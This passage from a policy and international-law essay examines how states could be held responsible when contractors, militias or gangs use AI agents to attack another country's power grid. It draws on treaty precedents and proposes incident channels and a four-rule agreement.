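Private companies could be more useful as witnesses. Another proposal would require cloud providers and host governments to report violations they discover. In the power-cut example, the third country could tell both A and B who had paid for the rented servers. Its report would be more credible than B's because it had no part in the dispute. However, a cloud provider would rarely recognise an attack until B supplied an address and a time. Companies may also fear losing customers if they become known for reporting them.

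### Asking through the incident channel

A clarification request is a formal question from one state to another about a suspicious event. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must answer such a request within ten days. The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could carry similar requests, but the September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so neither government has a treaty duty to reply.

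Proposals for a U.S.-China channel on AI have different purposes. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a way for American officials to reach technically capable Chinese counterparts quickly, for instance when a compromised AI system attacks infrastructure in several countries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' experience with military talks on maritime safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the wider dialogue to exchanging technical best practices. They write that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because the political and technical officials on the two sides did not match.

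Accusations could easily overwhelm a channel like this. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a former American diplomat recalls that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances". B would do better to give A the addresses and times of the attack and ask whether it knows who was using those machines. If A's agents had exceeded their orders, A would have a strong reason to say so before B retaliated. If A had ordered the attack, it would probably lie, but a specific lie is useful to B because later evidence may disprove it. B should wait to ask until the third country has secured the servers, since the question might prompt A to have them wiped.

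An accused state's explanation may not settle a dispute. In 1996 Cuba asked the United States to explain why an American plane had released something over Cuban territory, which Cuba suspected was crop-eating insects. Washington said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Cuba was not satisfied and asked for a meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took place in August 1997. The chairman later reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a firm conclusion impossible. Delay could be a greater problem when investigating AI violations, because computer records can disappear much faster than insects.

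A channel between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying. A channel between technical officials might be easier to keep open, because its use would attract less attention than a call between ministers.

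### Sharing evidence without revealing its source

B's best evidence may be an intercepted call that it cannot publish without losing the source, but it could use the call as a lead. For example, if the caller mentions a server, B can ask the host country to seize it, and investigators can then rely on the server's contents without hearing the recording. This works only if the lead points to something that others can examine.

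Another method is to let a trusted outsider check the secret material. In the MH17 inquiry, the United States gave Dutch prosecutors a written summary of its intelligence on the missile's path, and a Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor examined the classified data behind it. An AI company could use the same method for its logs, which may contain victims' data and reveal how the company detects misuse. But the Netherlands is an American ally, so a Dutch prosecutor's assurance would be unlikely to satisfy Russia or China. An inspector from a neutral country might be more convincing, but the accuser would have to trust that inspector with its secrets.

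Governments have also shown secret evidence to international officials in closed meetings. In February 1993 the United States showed satellite images to the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency to support its suspicion that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. The images persuaded the board, but North Korea refused the agency's request to inspect two sites and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

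Sharing leads with inspectors can also protect the accused state. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, foreign intelligence services told UN inspectors where to look for banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said that they found something at only three of the sites, and found no weapons of mass destruction. The inspections showed that the intelligence was poor, but this did not prevent the war.

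### Why no cyber attribution body exists

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 study by the American research institute RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, an independent organisation to investigate major cyberattacks. Technical, legal and policy experts from universities, research institutes and companies would investigate when a victim asked them to, then publish their findings for others to review. Governments would have no formal representation. Microsoft, which sponsored the study, was campaigning at the time for an attribution body as part of what it called a Digital Geneva Convention.

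Nobody has created the consortium. The governments with the best evidence have little reason to support it, because they would lose some control over when to accuse a rival. The experts might also contradict them or investigate their own operations. Companies already publish accusations under their own names, which brings them publicity and customers. To take part, they would have to share their clients' data with competitors.

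It is also difficult to decide whether governments should take part. If they stay out, the consortium is independent but lacks intercepted calls, bank records and any power to demand a server. Its experts might identify the contractor that attacked B without learning whether A had ordered the attack. If governments take part, they bring evidence but also the kind of quarrels that followed the work of the OPCW's team on Syria.

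The OPCW's team still did useful work, but it started with a treaty of nearly 200 parties, a budget, laboratories and a fact-finding mission. The United States and China have none of these for AI, and either could block a body that needed both countries' agreement.

They might more readily accept investigators with a smaller task, like that of the fact-finding mission in Syria. The investigators would report only what had happened, including whether AI agents had carried out the attack, and not who was responsible. A could then no longer argue that the outage was an equipment fault or that people had done the hacking by hand, but B would still have to prove who gave the order.

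## Rules an AI agreement could adopt

B has to prove who gave the order because the general law of state responsibility depends so heavily on instructions and control. States can change that by treaty. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles, the general rules do not apply where "special rules of international law" cover the same question. If A and B agree in a treaty that each will be responsible for its contractors' actions, B no longer has to meet the effective control test after a contractor's attack.

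### How a treaty displaces the general rules

According to the commission's commentary, a treaty can change whose acts count as the state's by setting its own definition of "State". The commission's example is the Convention against Torture, which covers torture that an official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in. The commission thought this definition was probably narrower than the general rules as a whole. The word "acquiescence" is still worth copying in an AI agreement, because under Article 8 an official's toleration of a private act does not make it the state's.

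Drafters have to state any special attribution rule explicitly. In the genocide case, Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts at different times and places, so the judges should ask whether Serbia controlled the operation as a whole, not each massacre. The ICJ rejected this argument and held that the rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrongful act unless states have "clearly expressed" a special one. B therefore could not persuade the same court to relax the test just because AI agents work fast and leave few witnesses.

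The general rules still apply to whatever a treaty leaves out. In 2007 an arbitration tribunal heard a dispute between two sweetener producers and Mexico under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. It found that NAFTA's investment chapter had its own rules on what counted as a breach but none on countermeasures, so general law governed whether Mexico could use them. Mexico lost, partly because it could have put pressure on the United States without harming investors. Similarly, an AI agreement that made states responsible for contractors but did not mention militias would leave militias under the effective control test.

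A special rule must be legally binding, and it applies only to the states that accept it. The US–China understandings of 2026 are political, so if one of them included a sentence about contractors, each government would know what the other expected, but a court would still apply the effective control test.

Drafters can also avoid the control tests by banning the state's own help to proxies. If the treaty forbids A to pay for attacks on B's grid, the payment itself breaches the treaty. B then needs to attribute only the conduct of whoever paid to A, which is easy if that person is an official. Existing treaties use both methods.

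### The Outer Space Treaty

Article VI of the 1967 treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. A private company's activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025) traces the clause to the Soviet Union, which originally wanted to ban private activity in space. Soviet lawyers reasoned that a country could let companies into space, but that other states should deal with its government rather than with businessmen. The American delegates accepted the clause after a small wording change. B has much the same interest in dealing with A rather than with A's contractor.

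Lawyers still disagree about the phrase "national activities". The traditional reading covers everything a country's nationals do in space. A rival reading covers only activities that the general rules already attribute to the state, which would exclude private companies. Jack Wright Nelson, in the Völkerrechtsblog article, expects similar results from both readings, because a state may not authorise what it is forbidden to do itself and has to supervise its companies anyway. That is reassuring for satellites, whose operators apply for licences. But whoever blacked out B's capital did not apply for one, and on the narrower reading B would again have to prove effective control.

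The clause also depends on launches being few and easy to monitor. Nelson writes that a rocket lifted off every 28 hours in 2025, or roughly 310 times. Other countries can see a launch, and the company behind it needs a launch site and a government's permission. But anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model without telling anybody. If A had to answer for every such use by its nationals, it would either be responsible for acts it could not see or have to monitor everyone's computers.

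Companies that break into foreign networks for governments are a much smaller group. The American programme announced in August 2026 already requires the government to vet and oversee them. Article VI could work almost as written for such companies.

### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's opening article (FAS, *Article I*), states promise never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids states to do. This promise is broader than the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which covered only knowing support, and it includes encouragement, which is not enough for attribution under Article 8. A similar clause in an AI agreement could apply to Russian media that promote KillNet's attacks, if the state directs the coverage, and to the target lists that Ukraine published for its IT army.

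The rule's weakness is that it covers only help *to engage in* the forbidden activity. State A can say that it paid its militia to guard a border and that the militia decided on its own to attack the grid.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to "prohibit natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing what the state itself may not do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VII National Implementation Measures*). The state must also "not permit" the forbidden activity in any place under its control. Its criminal laws must apply to its citizens abroad, but this requirement mentions only natural persons. A contractor could therefore avoid these laws by moving the work to a foreign subsidiary staffed by foreigners.

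New criminal laws would add little for AI, since attacking a power station is already a crime almost everywhere, presumably including in A. The words "not permit" are more useful because they cover police who know about the gang and leave it alone. The convention also supports these duties with inspectors, declared factories and lists of chemicals, but inspectors would have nothing comparable to work with when a model runs on a rented server.

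The Biological Weapons Convention has similar bans but no inspectors, which makes it the closer precedent. Its Article III, in the text from NTI (1972), bans transfers of biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" but forbids assistance only to states, groups of states and international organisations. The UN disarmament office's summary, UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, has "anyone" instead. A government accused of helping a militia could cite the treaty's narrower wording, so the drafters of an AI agreement would do better to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause.

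A ban on transfers would be awkward to apply to open-weight models, because publishing a model transfers it to everyone. A narrower rule could follow the biological convention, which bans pathogens only "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A could promise not to give anyone a model retrained to shut down substations, while still letting its companies publish general models. Even then, A might claim that the retrained model was for testing its own grid.

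Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden work on its territory or under its control, so passing a law is not enough. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a working group in Geneva that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

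The Soviet Union's conduct showed that a treaty's wording alone does little to prevent violations. The country helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a large biological weapons programme partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in the early 1970s. Western governments learned the details mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

### Resolution 1540

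The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that have signed no agreement. Its *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to "refrain from providing any form of support to non-State actors" that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce laws against such attempts. UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* also lists a duty to take other effective measures to keep the weapons from spreading to these groups. The council could make these duties binding because it had declared the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace, according to a legal briefing from Chatham House.

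Unlike a treaty between A and B, a resolution like this would bind the third country where the attackers rented their servers, and any state C that lent A a data centre.

Resolution 1540's main purpose, however, is to stop groups from acquiring weapons, and no government can stop a group from acquiring a model that is already public. An AI version would have to ban support for particular acts instead. It would also need a different definition of non-state actors, because the resolution's definition excludes people acting under a state's lawful authority, and so leaves out companies that a government openly licenses to hack. The larger obstacle is that the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions. The council could pass such a rule only if both wanted it, and could not punish either of them for breaking it.

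### Clauses in AI treaties and proposals

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, already covers AI systems used by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". Each party need only address the risks from other private actors' AI systems in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

That wording would fit A's contractor well, but the convention exempts activities that protect a party's national security interests and excludes national defence entirely. States mostly hire hackers for work in these two fields. The United States signed the convention in 2024, and China took no part in the negotiations.

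Other drafts restrict the technology. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Governments would mainly have to restrain private developers under such an agreement. A militia running a model that is already public would not exceed any limit on training.

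The proposals for the US–China talks contain even less about proxies. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks the two governments could "define red lines" on subjects including AI-enabled cyber operations and "third-party/non-state actor use". The last phrase could cover a state's proxies, or it could mean only the criminals and terrorists whom both governments already want to stop. Chris McGuire, a former American official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and put modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves do not discuss states that act through others.

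### A candidate package

The following four rules draw on the clauses above and the cases in earlier sections. They do not come from any government's draft, and their figures are illustrative.

1. *No acting through others.* Each party promises that it will not disrupt another party's electricity supply with AI agents. It also promises not to assist, encourage or induce anyone to disrupt that supply by any means.
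2. *A duty to investigate and answer.* A party that receives the time of an attack and the addresses involved must secure the relevant records within 24 hours, reply within ten days and report what it has found within 60. It must take reasonable steps against any attackers on its territory.
3. *Contractors and agencies.* Each party always answers for its military, intelligence and police agencies. It also answers for any company or person that they have paid for hacking, stolen data or access to networks in the past two years, even if the attack went beyond the contract or was for another client.
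4. *Responses that rise with the evidence.* Reasonable grounds entitle the injured party to ask questions and have records secured. If the charge is more likely true than not, it can demand an outside inquiry. It can claim compensation on clear and convincing evidence, but can impose sanctions only if it is nearly certain.

The ban on acting through others mentions AI only in its first sentence, so A cannot escape it by saying the militia chose to use AI agents. The ban also depends on results, not intentions, which rules out the excuse that A's own agents were only supposed to spy.

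The ten-day limit for a reply comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Missing a deadline would breach procedure but would not be a sign of guilt. The convention also requires each state to name a national authority as a point of contact. An AI agreement would need the same, because states must know where to send a request that has a 24-hour deadline.

The contractor rule defines contractors rather than listing them by name because a list would be easy to abuse. A could omit the company it meant to use. A public list would also give B's spies targets and show forgers whom to frame. The parties could still exchange confidential lists of firms they openly employ, such as those in the American programme, to avoid later disputes about them. The rule includes the phrase "stolen data" to cover purchases like those from i-Soon.

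Answering for a contractor means stopping the attack and paying for the damage, without implying that A ordered the blackout. Space law again offers a precedent. A 1972 convention makes a launching state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in January 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars. The Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability. States accept a rule like this more easily if paying does not label them as aggressors.

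The scale of responses must either fit the law on countermeasures or replace it. Under Article 51 of the 2001 Articles, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered". Under Article 52, B must first call on A to comply, then give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps such as temporarily freezing assets. The World Trade Organization is stricter and requires members to obtain authorisation before they retaliate. If an AI agreement also required this, and the authorising body insisted on direct proof, A could safely go back to using proxies. The package therefore leaves the decision to B, which would have to compensate A if B was wrong.

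### The power cut under these rules

| Variant | Rule that applies | What B still has to prove | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractor | Contractors and agencies | The company ran the agents, and an agency of A had paid it for hacking | Yes |
| 2. Militia | No acting through others | A's money or weapons helped this attack, or A encouraged it | Partly |
| 3. Gang | Duty to investigate and answer | A received the evidence and did too little | Yes, but only for A's inaction |
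| 4. Disguise | No acting through others | A's own service ran the agents | In law yes, in practice often not |

The package makes the most difference in the contractor case, because B does not have to prove that A ordered the attack. B can instead use the kind of evidence that investigators have found before, such as the Chinese ministry's payments in the QTFY case. In the earlier example, B was 93 per cent sure that A's contractor had carried out the attack but only 65 per cent sure that A had ordered it. If B is also 98 per cent sure that A paid the contractor, it can be about 91 per cent sure (0.93 × 0.98) that A must answer for the attack. That is enough for compensation and just enough for sanctions.

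This depends on the 93 per cent figure, which in that example came from a provider's logs. If the company had run an open-weight model and deleted the prompts, B might be only 60 per cent sure that the company was involved, and could demand an inquiry but not payment. Under the contractor rule, B does not have to prove the link between the company and the state, but it must still prove the link between the company and the attack.

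The militia is a harder case. If A's officers knew it was planning to attack power stations and kept paying it, A has assisted the attack. If they didn't know, A has probably kept its promise. B can change that for future attacks by sending A its evidence, because any later payment would then look like knowing support. The package would often fail to cover a militia's first attack, but would be more likely to cover a second.

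A stricter version would treat armed groups like contractors and make A answer for any group it arms or pays. That would cover the militia's first violation. It would also raise the same objection as overall control, that a militia could drag A into an unwanted dispute. Limiting the consequence to compensation would make such a dispute less dangerous, but governments that expect to arm rebels would still resist the rule.

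The gang's attack does not count as A's act. A breaks the agreement only if it ignores B's request or makes no reasonable effort to act on it, as Russia arguably did with the ransomware gangs after 2022. B could then complain of a clear breach, but a less serious one than causing the blackout.

The package is weakest against disguised attacks, and it might even make them more attractive. If A has to answer for its contractors, it gains less from hiring one and may prefer to have its own service pose as a gang. The duty to investigate is a modest deterrent. If A blames criminals, it must look for them, and it will then either produce suspects, explain why it cannot, or miss the deadline. Faking an investigation takes work and gives B more statements to check. A could still get away with a disguised attack once or twice, especially if the servers are in a country that has not joined the agreement.

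### Would states that use proxies sign?

Almost every state, including states that sponsor armed groups, has accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on helping "anyone" do what the treaty prohibits. In 2015 China and the United States both promised not to knowingly support hacking for commercial gain. A government that relies on contractors and militias has an obvious reason to refuse such rules, but it may also need protection from other states. China wants to keep the NSA out of its time service, for example, and the United States wants to keep Volt Typhoon out of its power companies.

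These signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because a state that expects to escape detection loses little by signing. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept undeclared weapons. The contractor rule, by contrast, would burden even a state that meant to comply. The United States would have to pay if one of its vetted companies let an agent loose in a foreign power grid, and China would have to answer for firms that sell to dozens of regional bureaus. Negotiators would probably drop this rule first, although it does the most to help B.

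War is another reason to refuse. The chemical convention applies "under any circumstances", but armies regularly attack electricity supplies, and the law of war sometimes allows it. The parties would probably insist on an exception for armed conflict. A might then claim that a conflict had already begun, so the exception should require a public declaration before the attack.

States may also be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A similar clause would let A withdraw, but only after giving B three months' warning.

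### Would strict responsibility invite frame-ups?

The contractor rule makes it easier to frame A through a contractor. Because the payments from A are real, someone would only have to fake the company's part in the attack, while under the general rules they would also have to fake A's control over it. A third state could steal the company's access key and copy its tools, and A would then be held responsible for the attack.

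The scale of responses limits the damage a planted clue can do. In the last example, a one-in-ten chance of forgery meant that even perfect-looking logs could raise B's suspicion from 20 to only about 71 per cent. That is just short of the roughly 75 per cent that clear and convincing evidence requires, so B could ask for an inquiry but not for money. A could also clear itself by opening one company's records, which is easier than proving that none of its agencies gave an order. This would give the company a reason to keep good records.

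The reply is less convincing if B starts out distrustful. If B's prior were 50 per cent, the same logs would raise that to 91 per cent. In such cases the package would need outside investigators to judge the evidence, at least before B imposed sanctions. That brings back the risk that an investigating body will demand more proof than anyone can find.

### What about states that cannot police their territory?

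Attackers can rent servers anywhere, and they will tend to choose countries with few investigators. A poor country might then face demands it cannot meet within 24 hours, while A, which ordered the attack, has enough staff to reply in time.

The duty to investigate requires a state to take reasonable steps, not to succeed, and what is reasonable depends on its means. Asking a hosting company to preserve a disk takes much less skill than tracing a gang. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its parties to give each other legal assistance, and an AI agreement could add technical help. For instance, a country that lacks experts could invite B's experts to copy the disk. If the country refused both to act and to accept help, lack of capacity would no longer explain its failure to investigate.

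Some states may pretend to be less capable than they are. A state seeking another's help can compare how the other government responds to its requests with how that government acts when its own interests are at stake. Past arrests, such as Russia's arrest of alleged members of the REvil ransomware group, are useful evidence of what a state can do.

### "Not arms control"

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in the US–China dialogue "the parties should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". They want each government to explain how it tests models and reduces risks, without trading concessions, so that the other can copy whatever seems useful. They think red lines might follow once the two governments have regained a minimum of trust.

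They are probably right about the next year or two. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* also expects no single arms-control treaty. It predicts a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks that both sides recognise, such as cybersecurity. It attributes much of the difficulty to bureaucracy. In both countries, the experts who can evaluate models tend not to be the officials with authority. An office with that problem would struggle to meet a ten-day deadline for answering a question about an attack.

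But parts of the package do not need a treaty. The duty to answer could begin as a working practice of the planned incident channel, with no penalty for a late reply. The contractor rule could begin with the two governments separately announcing that they take responsibility for companies they pay to hack. This would follow the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, which MacCarthy and Schonander offer as a model because each government adopted the policy for its own reasons.

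Such statements can occasionally bind a state legally. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had shown that it intended to be bound. Washington and Beijing would probably word their statements to avoid that result. In that case, B could cite A's promise against it after a contractor's attack, but a court would still ask whether A had effective control.
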